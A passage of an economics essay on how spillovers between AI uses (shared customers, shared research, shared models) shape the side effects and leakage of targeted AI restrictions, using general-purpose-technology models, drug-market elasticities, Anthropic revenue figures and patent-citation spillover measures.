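# How spillovers between AI applications complicate targeted pauses and restrictions

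## What a targeted restriction is and why uses of AI are linked

In 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes, asked leading AI companies to pause research that uses AI to find weaknesses in encryption. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused this research, according to two unnamed people cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

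The request is an example of a targeted restriction, which is a pause, ban, filter or licence aimed at one use of AI, or one ability, rather than at AI in general. Such a measure is hard to aim because the uses of AI are mostly linked. Code-breaking, for example, draws on models, chips and ideas that also serve medicine and software engineering. Stopping it may slow those fields down, and progress in those fields may produce the code-breaking ability anyway.

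A spillover occurs when work on one use of AI affects progress on another. Spillovers can run in either direction. For example, income from selling coding assistants may pay for a model that later helps chemists, and a training method that chemists devise may later improve coding assistants.

### General-purpose technologies

Economists encountered this problem with older technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, gave the name "general-purpose technology" to a few inventions that seem to drive whole eras of growth, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer. A technology qualifies if many sectors use it, it can keep improving, and its improvement makes research and development in those sectors more productive. The industries that use the technology and build their own innovations on it are called its application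 sectors.

The electric motor shows how this works. In a factory without electricity, a steam engine drove the machines directly through belts. In an electrified factory, a dynamo turned the engine's motion into current, and wires carried the current to motors that turned it back into motion. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, point out that replacing belts with motors saved energy in all but the simplest arrangements. Factory owners made a further gain by adopting less centralised designs, since they no longer had to lay out a building around its belts. These designs are the complementary innovation in the definition, because the new technology made it worthwhile for its users to invent something of their own. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, trace a marked acceleration of productivity in US manufacturing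 after the First World War to the factory system built on the dynamo.

Baily and colleagues contrast the light bulb with the dynamo. Almost every workplace could use light bulbs, but the direct gain ended once every workplace had them. Yet even the light bulb had a spillover. Baily and colleagues mention in a footnote that demand for lighting led to central power stations. People who wanted light paid for a supply of electricity that could also run motors.

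Most recent reviews classify AI as a general-purpose technology, with varying confidence. *AI and the Economy* (2026) states without qualification that AI meets all three conditions. A 2025 OECD study, *Is generative AI a general purpose technology?*, is more cautious and finds that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) has "considerable potential to qualify". The most detailed case is in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026). This version, published in a peer-reviewed journal, calls the evidence "suggestive", whereas the 2025 version called it "substantial".

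Continuing improvement is the easiest part to show. Baily and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. The price of a unit of computing on graphics chips fell by about 24 per cent a year from 2007 to 2024. Wide use is harder to measure because survey results depend on who is sampled. The US Census Bureau sampled 200,000 firms of all sizes and found about 17 per cent using AI in March 2026. A few months earlier, the consultancy McKinsey found 88 per cent in a sample with a high share of large corporations. In a Gallup poll in late 2025, half of American workers said they had used AI at work, but only 13 per cent used it daily.

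Complementary innovation matters most for spillovers, but there is the least evidence about it. Baily and colleagues list ChatGPT itself, which they count as an interface built on top of a model, along with coding assistants, kits for connecting models to robots, and agents that handle medical paperwork. Much of the list comes from companies that build models or sell software and chips. The list shows that people are inventing things on top of AI, but not how much more productive research in a hospital or a factory has become as a result.

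An older complaint is that the concept of a general-purpose technology is too loosely defined to settle any question. The economic historian Alexander Field observed that the cotton gin had enormous effects despite having only one purpose, while the felt-tipped pen has endless purposes but hardly any effect. Scholars also disagree about how many general-purpose technologies there have been. Some count two or three since the industrial revolution, while Baily and colleagues reproduce a list of sixteen that begins with the domestication of plants.

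Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, defend the concept of a general-purpose technology but concede that membership is "a matter of degree". They argue that the electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did by 1990, but that no one can name the year it crossed over. Economists accept the same imprecision when they classify industries as monopolies or oligopolies. The paper's definition has six characteristics, including the lack of close substitutes, which rules out the felt-tipped pen.

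That defence seems good enough to keep the term, but calling AI a general-purpose technology only gives a regulator a reason to expect spillovers, not an estimate of their size. The point about substitutes is more useful. A slowdown in general AI models has little effect on a hospital that can do a job nearly as well with older software, but it affects patients if the hospital has no such substitute.

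### How one model serves many uses

A hospital and a criminal can use the same trained AI model, whereas two factories with electric motors each had their own.

Uses of AI were not always linked in this way. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build older, task-specific systems. They collect examples of a task with the right answers, such as loan applications and whether each borrower repaid, and train a model to reproduce the answers. A new task usually requires a new model, so a ban on software that screens tenants would not change a model that scores loan applicants.

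General-purpose models are trained differently. In one common method, developers hide words in a huge body of text and train the model to fill them in, so the text itself provides the right answers. To do this well for arbitrary sentences, the model has to form an internal representation of language, which it can then use for tasks it wasn't trained to do. Users can prompt the model, which means giving it instructions without changing it, or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of the task they have in mind. Fine-tuning doesn't require users to know how the developers built the model, or developers to know what the users want it for.

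Wang and colleagues conclude that the law should regulate uses of AI and their effects, not models. The uses of a general model have little in common except the model's technical properties, such as its size and the computing power used to train it, and these are poor proxies for harm. Rules written for models tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

This argument is persuasive for hiring or lending, where the user is an identifiable company that a regulator already oversees. It is less persuasive for hacking, because a rule against a use leaves the ability in the model and works only to the extent that someone can find and deter the people who would misuse it. People who worry about hackers or bioterrorists therefore look for ways to intervene before anyone uses the model.

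### Where a restriction can act

A restriction can apply at several points between the chip factory and the user. A government can limit chips or the data centres that house them. It can limit training, either by capping the computing power used to train a model or by requiring data filtering, the removal of material on a dangerous subject from the training data. It can block release, so that a finished model stays inside the company. It can restrict access, which lets a model out but controls who may use it and which requests it will fulfil. Finally, it can restrict use by forbidding an activity regardless of which model a person uses. The code-breaking pause is a restriction on use, since the companies kept their models but stopped applying them to one kind of problem.

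Restrictions are already in use at the other layers too. At the release layer, the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several models, as VandeHei reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026). At the access layer, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used encryption (Anthropic, 2026).

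Restrictions near the start of this chain are hard to evade but affect almost all uses of AI. The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a moratorium on data centres would hold back AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, although AlphaFold has little to do with the dangers that prompt such proposals. Restrictions near the end of the chain spare more of the harmless uses but are easier to evade. Access controls, for instance, stop working once a developer publishes a model for download, because anyone can then run a copy without them. Data filtering is a partial exception because it acts early, at training, but targets a single subject.

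A restriction can also miss its target by limiting the wrong stage of AI development. According to figures in felipecalerof's post, the final training run accounts for only about a tenth of the computing power that a company uses for research and development. Most of the rest goes to experiments, which produce better methods. A cap on training runs doesn't limit those experiments, so the methods keep improving. felipecalerof recommends limiting the computing power for research as a whole, with a cap on individual training runs as a backstop.

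### Side effects and leakage

A targeted restriction can go wrong in two ways, and people arguing about AI policy often confuse them. A side effect is the slowing of uses that nobody meant to restrict, which adds to the restriction's drawbacks. Leakage makes the restriction less effective, because progress on the restricted use continues through unrestricted uses or other developers.

In a hypothetical world with two uses of AI, medicine and hacking, a government bans all work on hacking. Hacking work here means training or selling models for breaking into computers, including models used legitimately to test a client's defences.

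In one version of this world, security companies had been among the biggest buyers of AI models. The ban cuts off that revenue, so developers can afford fewer improvements, and hospitals get a better diagnostic model two years later than they would have. No foreign developer takes up the forbidden work, and training a model on medical records doesn't make it any better at breaking into computers. The ban achieves its purpose without leakage, but has the side effect of delaying better diagnosis for patients.

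In another version, security companies had bought very little, and the ban doesn't slow medicine. But hospitals want models that can write and repair the software their equipment runs on, and a model that can repair software can also find the flaws a hacker would use. Hacking ability therefore rises nearly as fast as before, and the ban achieves almost nothing. The same could happen if a developer abroad ignored the ban, even if training models for medicine taught them no hacking skills.

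The side effect is the difference between medical progress with the ban and without it. The leakage is the share of the expected progress in hacking that happens despite the ban. If hacking ability would have risen by ten points on some test in a year without the ban, and rises by seven with it, then seven tenths of the progress has leaked. Neither comparison is easy to make, because we can't observe the same period both with and without the ban.

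Reducing a restriction's side effects on other uses can also make the restricted ability more likely to leak. Suppose a ban on AI for hacking slows general models, which could otherwise gain hacking ability despite the ban. The slowdown would hold back medical uses, but it would also limit the leak. A more precise ban that spared medicine entirely would leave that route open. More precise restrictions are therefore not always better, at least for someone who cares only about the restricted ability. Side effects can also be beneficial, since a restriction can speed up the uses it leaves alone.

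Which of these outcomes to expect depends on what the two uses have in common. They may share customers, so that buyers of one help pay for models and chips the other needs. They may share ideas, so that a method developed for one solves a problem in the other. Sharing a model links them more closely still, because training that improves one ability can improve another, and removing one can damage another. Both uses also draw on the same pool of researchers, investment and computing power, so resources freed by a ban on hacking may go to medicine or to something more dangerous.

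## How losing one group of customers slows the shared technology

A ban on one use of AI takes customers away from the companies that build general models, and those customers were helping to pay for models that hospitals, banks and schools also use. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg modelled this kind of dependence between sectors in the paper that gave general-purpose technologies their name. They had semiconductors in mind and did not model bans, but their model is simple enough that we can remove one sector and work out what happens to the rest.

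### A model of the shared technology and its users

The model covers a single period. One producer makes the shared technology and chooses its quality, z, which for a microprocessor would include clock speed and the number of transistors. Many application sectors buy the technology, and each sector a chooses the level of its own technology, Tₐ, which for makers of personal computers would include the effective speed of the finished machine. Each player takes the others' choices as given.

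An application sector picks the Tₐ that makes this difference as large as possible:

πₐ(w, z, Tₐ) − Cₐ(Tₐ)

The first term is what the sector earns before paying for research. It rises with z and Tₐ and falls with w, the price of the shared technology. The second term is the cost of the research needed to reach Tₐ.

The crucial assumption is that improving a general-purpose technology makes its users' research more productive, which is part of the definition of such a technology. This "innovational complementarity" means that ∂²πₐ/∂z∂Tₐ is positive for any sector that buys the technology. For example, a company that sells diagnostic software gets more out of a year's work on its product if the underlying model reads scans well. When z rises, the sector therefore does more research, and Tₐ rises too.

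The producer's choice of quality, z, depends in turn on the sectors' own technology. The producer sells to every sector at the price w, and each unit costs c to make, so its profit before research costs is (w − c) multiplied by total sales. It improves quality until the extra profit from a slightly higher z only just covers the cost of the extra research. Sectors with better technology of their own buy more and value quality more, so a rise in any one Tₐ raises the producer's best choice of z.

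In equilibrium, nobody wants to change their choice given what the others are doing. There is usually more than one equilibrium. In a low one, the producer does little research because its customers do little, and the customers do little because the technology is poor. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg compare the best equilibrium with what a planner would choose for society as a whole. The planner would choose a higher z and a higher Tₐ in every sector. This result assumes that better quality is worth at least as much to the users as to the producer, which they call plausible but do not prove.

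The market falls short for two reasons. The first is a vertical externality between the producer and each application sector. Each side pays for its own research, but some of the benefit goes to the other. The producer has to charge more than c to recover its research costs, but any price above c reduces what a customer can gain from inventing something. If the producer charged exactly c, customers would have the right incentive but the producer would have none.

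The second is a horizontal externality between the application sectors. When one sector buys more, the producer improves z, and every other sector gets the improvement without paying the first sector for it. The US Defense Department was such a buyer in the 1950s and 1960s. It would pay a great deal for electronic components far more advanced than anyone could then make, and its promises to buy reduced its suppliers' risk. The Bell System and IBM, as large private buyers, also contributed to fundamental advances in microelectronics. In the nineteenth century, railways and steamships needed stronger rails and boilers, and other industries benefited from the better materials.

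### What happens when one sector closes

Suppose a government closes the security companies that buy AI models, as in the hypothetical ban on hacking work described earlier. Improving a model still costs the producer as much as before, because the research is the same however many people use the result. But the improvement now earns money from fewer buyers, so the producer chooses a lower z.

The company that makes diagnostic software now gains less from its own research, so it does less of it and its Tₐ falls. With a less advanced product, it buys less from the producer and gains less from further improvements in quality, so the producer cuts back again. A few sectors that barely profited from the technology also stop using it, which shrinks the market further. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe the same downward spiral when they explain why the market innovates less than a planner would.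 They present the steps only as an illustration, because everything in a one-period model adjusts at once. The spiral normally ends at a new equilibrium with a somewhat lower z. But if the closed sector was large enough, the high equilibrium could disappear, leaving only the low one.

A lower price could offset part of the loss. A producer that charges all its buyers the same price sets it based on their combined demand. If the closed sector was the least sensitive to price, the producer may charge the remaining sectors less.

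The model also implies that revenue is an imperfect guide to a sector's importance. The producer's incentive to improve z is the profit margin multiplied by the extra sales that better quality brings. Customers who would be happy with last year's version add almost nothing to this incentive, however much they spend, so a smaller group that always buys the best version available matters far more.

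### How strongly innovation responds to demand

The model predicts that the remaining sectors lose something, but not how much. Much of the evidence on the effect's size comes from the drug industry, where each disease has its own market and researchers can count new products.

It is hard to measure how market size affects the number of new drugs, because a good new drug also creates its own market. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) therefore used changes in the age structure of the US population. When a large generation reaches middle age, drugs for middle-aged people gain potential customers, regardless of which drugs are being developed. Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1 per cent larger market brought 4 to 6 per cent more new drugs (an elasticity of 4 to 6). This count includes generic drugs, which are copies of existing ones, but a version of the paper dated January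 2004 reported an elasticity of about 5 for non-generic drugs, so copying does not explain the whole response.

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, put the elasticity at 0.23, about twenty times smaller than the earlier estimate. They counted the new chemical entities launched for each class of disease and compared this with how much patients, insurers and governments were willing to spend on treatment over the lifetime of a patent, according to the working-paper version (Seabright, Scott Morton and colleagues, *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*). On average, one new drug required $2.5 billion of additional revenue. Dubois and colleagues consider that plausible, given accounting estimates of $800 million to $1 billion for the cost of inventing a drug.

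A study of Medicare Part D, quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, falls between the two. Part D extended older Americans' insurance to the prescription drugs they take at home. The study found an elasticity of about 2.8 for drug approvals, and drug trials increased most in the classes that Medicare patients use most.

The lower estimates seem the better guide for AI. An elasticity of 5 can't easily hold for a whole industry, because 1 per cent more revenue doesn't pay for 5 per cent more research unless companies spend a growing share of their income on it or research gets cheaper. It can hold for one category of drugs, since a company can move chemists from a shrinking market to a growing one. The high estimates may therefore partly reflect companies moving research between categories. When a general AI model loses a group of customers, the remaining users are affected by the change in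 total effort that goes into the model, which is probably smaller than the high estimates imply.

Demand may also have less effect on basic science than on products. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), in *Market Size and Research*, found no causal effect of Medicare Part D, in its first decade, on the biomedical research from which later drugs come. If AI is similar, closing one use would delay products more than it delayed the ideas behind them. The comparison is loose, however, because the companies that sell AI models also do much of the basic research.

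### An illustrative calculation

A rough estimate of the slowdown in other uses needs three numbers:

slowdown elsewhere = share of demand × response of innovation to demand × dependence on the shared technology

The share of demand is the restricted use's share of the market before the restriction. The response is the elasticity. Dependence is the part of the other uses' progress that comes from the shared technology rather than their own work. Dependence would be high for a company that adds little to a general model and low for a hospital that can fall back on older software.

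Suppose the response is 0.5 and the dependence is 0.6. The first figure is in the lower part of the range for drugs, and the second is a guess. Banning a use with 2 per cent of demand then slows improvement in the shared technology by 1 per cent and progress in the other uses by 0.6 per cent, a loss of about two days' progress a year. Banning a use with 40 per cent of demand slows the shared technology by 20 per cent and the other uses by 12 per cent, a loss of more than six weeks' progress a year.

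These figures leave out the further demand lost when the other uses advance more slowly. In the second case, the other uses make up 60 per cent of the original market and are 12 per cent less advanced than they would have been. If their purchases fall in proportion, the shared technology loses a further 7.2 per cent of its original demand, which sets the other uses back another 2.2 per cent. Each further round is smaller, and the total setback comes to about 14.6 per cent. When the lost use is only 2 per cent of the market, the total is about 0.85 per cent.

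The formula works best for small changes and low elasticities. With an elasticity of 5, banning the 40 per cent use would reduce the others' progress by 120 per cent, which is impossible. Even within the plausible range, the choice of elasticity matters about as much as the choice of use. Banning the 40 per cent use reduces the others' progress by 5.5 per cent at an elasticity of 0.23 and by 24 per cent at an elasticity of 1.

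### Which uses pay for AI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed accounts in October 2026 when it applied to sell shares on the stock market. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives its sales for the first half of the year. The accounts divide these sales by how customers pay, not by what they use the models for. About 80 per cent came from customers who pay by usage and about 20 per cent from subscriptions, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (华尔街见闻, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. Estimating sales for particular uses requires combining these figures with other evidence.

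Coding is the largest measured use of Anthropic's models. The company's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) reports that the whole company was then earning at a rate of $14 billion a year, so Claude Code's share was about 18 per cent. Coding as a whole must account for more, because programmers also use Claude through its chat window and other companies' tools.

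Conversation counts give a higher figure for coding, but they are a poor measure of spending. In the March report of its Economic Index, which classifies samples of conversations, Anthropic (2026) found that computing and mathematical tasks made up 35 per cent of conversations on its consumer website. Coding work was also moving from the website to the interface through which software calls the model directly. In the June report, Anthropic (2026) found that code and technical work made up only about a sixth of the output in chat and in Cowork, its agent for office work. But a conversation about building an app used more than three times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the median work conversation, and a typical explanation used about a fifth as many.

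Spending among business users is also very uneven. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that employees with a Claude account at work who don't use Claude Code cost their companies less than $75 a month on average. 华尔街见闻 adds that the top 5 per cent of Claude Code users in such companies spend about twenty times as much. A 40 per cent share for coding is therefore conceivable, although no published figure confirms it.

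Companionship's share of revenue is much harder to estimate. Personal conversations made up 42 per cent of the total on Anthropic's website in February 2026, but these include conversations about sports scores and home repairs as well as emotional support. People who talk to Claude for company pay by subscription, if they pay at all, and the 20 per cent of revenue that comes from subscriptions also includes accounts that companies buy for their staff. Companionship must therefore be a small part of Anthropic's revenue, unless firms that run companion apps are buying large amounts of usage. Companionship may be the entire business of those firms, in which case a ban would close them.

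The evidence on security is about its contribution to growth, not its share of revenue. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* credits Anthropic's growth to demand for coding and, more recently, to Mythos, a model that found more than 10,000 previously unknown software flaws. Security would have to bring in a tenth of revenue for a complete ban on it to reduce progress in other uses by 3 per cent. A ban on attacks alone would reduce that progress far less, because companies could still pay for defence.

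*How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes* (van Ess, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate, from the filing, that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, or at least $814 million, came from people who broke its rules. The estimate covers breaches of commercial terms as well as of the usage policy, so only some of the money can have come from dangerous uses. If we treat it as a ceiling on what Anthropic earns from uses it already forbids, perfect enforcement would hardly slow the technology for anyone else.

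Anthropic's accounts contain little information about military use. No single customer provided more than 10 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together provided about 25 per cent. So no single defence ministry is as important a customer for Anthropic as the Defense Department once was for the microelectronics industry. Sales to defence contractors could add to the military share of revenue, and another developer's military share could be quite different.

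The table applies the illustrative values of 0.5 and 0.6 to these figures, before any spiral.

| Part of Anthropic's revenue | Share | Progress lost by other uses if it disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, February 2026 | about 18% | about 5.4% |
| All subscriptions, first half of 2026 | about 20% | about 6% |
| Customers who break its rules, first nine months of 2026 | 5–7% | 1.5–2.1% |
| Largest single customer, first nine months of 2026 | 10% at most | 3% at most |

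Coding probably matters more than its share of revenue suggests, because programmers pay for quality. In the June report, Opus, then the most capable class of model available to most customers, handled 54 per cent of Claude Code sessions but only 10 per cent of conversations in chat and Cowork. In the March report, website users chose Opus for 34 per cent of software developers' tasks and 12 per cent of tutors' tasks. Programmers therefore give Anthropic a stronger reason to raise z than people who want a recipe or a friendly conversation do.

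All this describes one company with unusually many programmers among its customers. An AI company that gets most of its revenue from consumer subscriptions would lose less from a ban on coding applications and more from a ban on companionship applications.

### Money that arrives before revenue

AI companies do not depend on current customers to pay for current research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. A company in that position could lose a tenth of its sales and keep all its researchers working. On this view, progress depends much less on customers than the model implies.

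But investors put in the money because they expect customers later. The drug studies allow for this. Seabright and colleagues measured spending over the whole life of a patent, because companies consider that total before they start to develop a drug. Funding in advance therefore changes when a restriction has its effect, but doesn't remove the effect. A six-month pause on one use makes little difference to a ten-year forecast, so it should have little effect on research into general models. A permanent ban lowers the forecast as soon as the government announces it, even if the banned use has not yet earned anything. For the same reason, current revenue understates the importance of a use that investors expect to grow, such as robots or automated research.

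Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, by Mowshowitz's estimate, which is about twelve years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Rijo estimates that it owes at least $269 billion to Amazon, Google and Microsoft alone. In the short run these commitments protect the remaining uses, because the company has to pay for the computers even if a ban leaves some of them idle. Over several years they make a large loss of customers more dangerous, since revenue would fall while the bills stayed the same. A ban on coding would cause a large enough loss to create this danger, but a ban on companionship probably wouldn't.

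Customers may also switch to uses that remain legal. A bank that can no longer buy automated attacks on its own systems may spend the money on software that repairs them. If half of the lost spending moved to legal uses, the 40 per cent ban in the example would reduce progress in the other uses by 6 per cent instead of 12.

### How video games paid for AI's chips

The calculation counts only uses that already depend on the shared technology, so it misses any that nobody has thought of yet. The best-known example is the graphics chip. To draw a video game scene, a computer calculates the colour of millions of pixels many times a second, repeating the same simple arithmetic for each one. From the 1990s, Nvidia and its competitors sold chips that did many of these operations at once, and players kept paying for faster ones.

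Training a neural network turned out to need much the same thing, because most of the work is multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its chips for tasks other than graphics. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a network on two Nvidia gaming cards and won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Their success led many other researchers to take up deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Games still brought in more than half of Nvidia's revenue in its financial year to January 2016, while data centres brought in about 7 per cent.

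This was the kind of horizontal externality that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe, and it reached a sector that barely existed when the spending began. A regulator considering a ban on violent video games in 2000 might have asked how it would affect film animation or engineering design, but would have had no reason to ask about machine translation. Semiconductors have a similar history, since the first products to contain transistors were hearing aids.

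Nobody can say how much a ban on games would have delayed deep learning, because film studios or scientific laboratories might have paid for similar chips a few years later. The example is also famous because the spillover was so large, and nobody collects examples of customers whose spending led to nothing else. It suggests that estimates of spillovers based on known uses will tend to be too low, especially for customers who push a component well beyond what others need. But it doesn't show which of today's uses will have a similar spillover, so any industry facing a ban can cite it equally well. The same line of chips now also runs the models that people use for hacking, so the spillover was not entirely harmless.

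## How research for one use helps another

A ban on hacking models would end the security companies' research as well as their purchases, and some of that research would have been useful in other fields. A method that lets a model search a long program for flaws might also help it search a patient's medical records. A company that makes medical software could copy the method from a published paper, or hire someone who had worked on it. Economists call this a knowledge spillover. Nobody pays the company that did the research for this benefit, so it doesn't appear in any accounts, and economists have to infer it from what happens to other companies.

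### Measuring how close two companies' research is

To measure how much companies benefit from each other's research, researchers usually assume that companies learn most from others working on similar technology, and they judge the similarity from patents. Testing how each company's productivity responds to every other company's research would run into what Van Reenen (2022), in *Innovation Policies*, calls a "serious curse of dimensionality", because a sample of 2,000 companies contains about 4 million such links, far too many to estimate.

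The economist Adam Jaffe proposed the standard measure in 1986. The US patent office sorts patents into several hundred technology classes. For each company i, let Tᵢ be the list of shares of its patents that fall in each class. The closeness of companies i and j is then

closeness(i, j) = (Tᵢ · Tⱼ) / (|Tᵢ| × |Tⱼ|)

The numerator is the sum, over all classes, of the product of the two companies' shares in each class. The denominator is the product of the lengths of the two lists of shares, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared shares. Closeness is 0 for two companies with no class in common and 1 for two with the same mix.

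Suppose there are only three patent classes: language, images and chemistry. Company A has half its patents in language and half in images, company B has half in images and half in chemistry, and company C has all of them in chemistry. For A and B, the numerator is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the denominator is 0.5, so their closeness is 0.5. For A and C, closeness is 0 because they have no patents in the same class.

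The spillover pool is the research a company could learn from. It adds up every other company's research stock, G, weighted by closeness:

pool(i) = sum over all other companies j of closeness(i, j) × Gⱼ

A research stock is a company's accumulated spending on research and development (R&D), with older spending counting for less. If B has a stock of $10 billion and C has a stock of $4 billion, A's pool is (0.5 × $10 billion) + (0 × $4 billion), or $5 billion.

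The measure's zero for A and C is a weakness, since chemists can learn from work on images. A refined version treats two patent classes as related if the same companies often patent in both. This matters for AI because a patent on detecting intrusions and one on reading scans may use the same method but fall in different classes.

### What other companies gain, and what rivals lose

*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) used measures of this kind and found that research by US companies returned at least twice as much to society as to the companies that paid for it. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) extended the data to 2015 and to 1,985 companies. It estimated that an extra dollar of research returned about 58 cents a year to society and 14 cents to the company, a ratio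 of roughly four to one. An earlier version, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, reported that the ratio had risen from three.

Companies with similar patents may also prosper together for reasons unrelated to learning, such as a wave of enthusiasm for their technology. Both studies therefore used changes in tax credits for research. When a US state makes its credit more generous, research gets cheaper for companies with laboratories there. If those companies then do more research and a company elsewhere with similar patents does better, a shared cause is a less likely explanation.

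In the update, this method cut the pool's estimated effect on companies' market value by about two thirds, so enthusiasm probably explained much of the simpler result. The estimated effect on productivity did not shrink. With the same workers and equipment, a 1 per cent larger pool raised sales by 0.24 per cent in the simpler estimate and 0.29 per cent in the estimate using tax credits.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a ban on one use would lower another company's productivity. Suppose the banned use supplies 5 per cent of that company's pool. Losing that 5 per cent would lower the company's productivity by about 1.2 per cent. The effect would build up slowly, because a ban stops new research but leaves existing research in place. If research loses 15 per cent of its value each year, a common assumption in this literature, productivity would be less than 0.2 per cent lower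 after one year.

Research by competitors lowers a company's value by taking customers away. Lucking and his co-authors measured this effect separately, using the industries in which companies make their sales. In the estimates based on tax credits, a 10 per cent larger pool of technologically similar research raised a company's market value by about 1 per cent, and a 10 per cent larger pool of competitors' research lowered it by almost as much. Competitors' research had no clear effect on productivity.

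Banning one AI application can leave other developers with less research to learn from, but it can also reduce the competition they face. A ban on hacking tools would have only the first effect on a company that makes diagnostic software, because the two products don't compete. Two developers of general models use similar technology and compete with each other, so if a restriction applied to only one of them, the other could still benefit overall despite having less to learn from.

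The four-to-one ratio is also an average over different kinds of research. Bloom and his co-authors found that smaller companies' research returned less to society because these companies tend to work in technological niches. Stopping research in a niche should therefore harm others less, per dollar of research lost, than stopping it in a field whose research many others use.

### Fields that feed many others

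Jaffe's measure of closeness is the same in both directions, but learning often runs mostly one way. Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, traced its direction through the citations in more than 36 million patents from around the world. For each pair among 131 fields, they calculated the share of one field's citations that went to the other. A few fields received citations from almost all the others but cited them very little. Medical science ranked first by this standard, computing second and the class that includes semiconductors third.

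Liu and Ma found that a field's new patents are linked to earlier patents in the fields it cites, but not to earlier patents in the fields that cite it. If citations only reflected two fields being active at the same time, both links should appear. The result suggests that knowledge flows from the cited field to the one citing it.

A hypothetical example with three uses of AI shows why a use's position matters. Each row of the table gives the shares of one field's knowledge that come from research on coding, security and companionship.

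| Field | From coding | From security | From companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Security | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Companionship | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

In Liu and Ma's model, a share of 0.50 means that 1 per cent less knowledge in coding makes security research 0.5 per cent less productive. Companionship research draws nothing directly from security, but a loss of security knowledge still makes it less productive, because it draws half its knowledge from coding, which draws on security.

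The model adds up all these routes by giving each field a weight, called its innovation centrality. A field's weight is the sum of the weights of all the fields that draw on it, including itself, each multiplied by the share it draws from that field. The weights must add up to 1, and here they are about 0.71 for coding, 0.21 for security and 0.07 for companionship. Coding's weight, for example, is 0.80 × 0.71 + 0.50 × 0.21 + 0.50 × 0.07, or about 0.71.

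The long-run loss of growth from a cut in one field's research is

loss of growth = λ × weight × ln(research before / research after)

where λ is the speed at which new research adds to knowledge. Liu and Ma estimate λ at 0.17 a year. Suppose knowledge in all three fields was growing by 20 per cent a year. Halving companionship research lowers growth to about 19.2 per cent, halving security research lowers it to 17.5 per cent, and halving coding research lowers it to 11.6 per cent. The same proportional cut does ten times as much damage in coding as in companionship.

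This assumes the researchers who lose their work don't join another field. If each field started with a third of the researchers and all those who left companionship moved to coding, growth would rise to about 24 per cent.

The formula doesn't work for a complete ban. As research in a field approaches zero, the logarithm grows without limit, because in the model a field can never fully replace a source of knowledge, even one that supplies only 5 per cent of what it uses. Real researchers find substitutes, so the model is more useful for ranking fields than for estimating the effect of closing one completely.

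The side effects of restricting a field depend on how much other fields take from it, which the table shows in that field's column. Leakage depends on how much the field takes from others, which is shown in its row. Other fields take fairly little from security, but coding accounts for half of security's row. A ban on security research alone would therefore slow coding only a little, and coding research would keep producing knowledge that makes the banned work easier for anyone who takes it up later.

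Spillovers also take time. In Liu and Ma's patent data, the effect of earlier research on other fields halves about every four years, so only about 16 per cent of the total effect arrives in the first year. Most of the side effects of a six-month pause would therefore come after it ended. Ideas in AI probably spread faster than this average, which covers fields from furniture to organic chemistry.

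A regulator can't use purchases between industries to work out which ones learn from which. Liu and Ma compared the citation network with the network of purchases between industries and found a correlation of only 0.32 in the United States, and between 0.19 and 0.41 in the ten countries with the most patents. The revenue shares in the previous section are therefore a poor guide to how research for one use helps another. The methods that all the other uses need could come from a use that pays for little of a model's development rather than from a profitable one.

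The effects of a restriction also depend on which country imposes it. About 70 per cent of the citations in US patents go to other US patents, whereas in China, South Korea and Germany the domestic share is well below half. A US restriction on a central field would therefore slow research in many countries. A German restriction would not affect most of the sources that German researchers draw on, which would limit the side effects at home but allow more leakage.

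### Surveillance contracts and commercial software

Patent studies cover the whole economy. The closest evidence on AI itself comes from China, where police departments hire private companies to recognise faces in video from street cameras. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examines whether this work led the companies to produce more software for shops and other commercial customers.

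A police contract gives a company a great deal of video to train on, and the company can reuse the video, or the algorithm trained on it, in other products. The contract could have held back those products instead, because a company has a limited number of engineers, and those building a police system aren't building one for shops.

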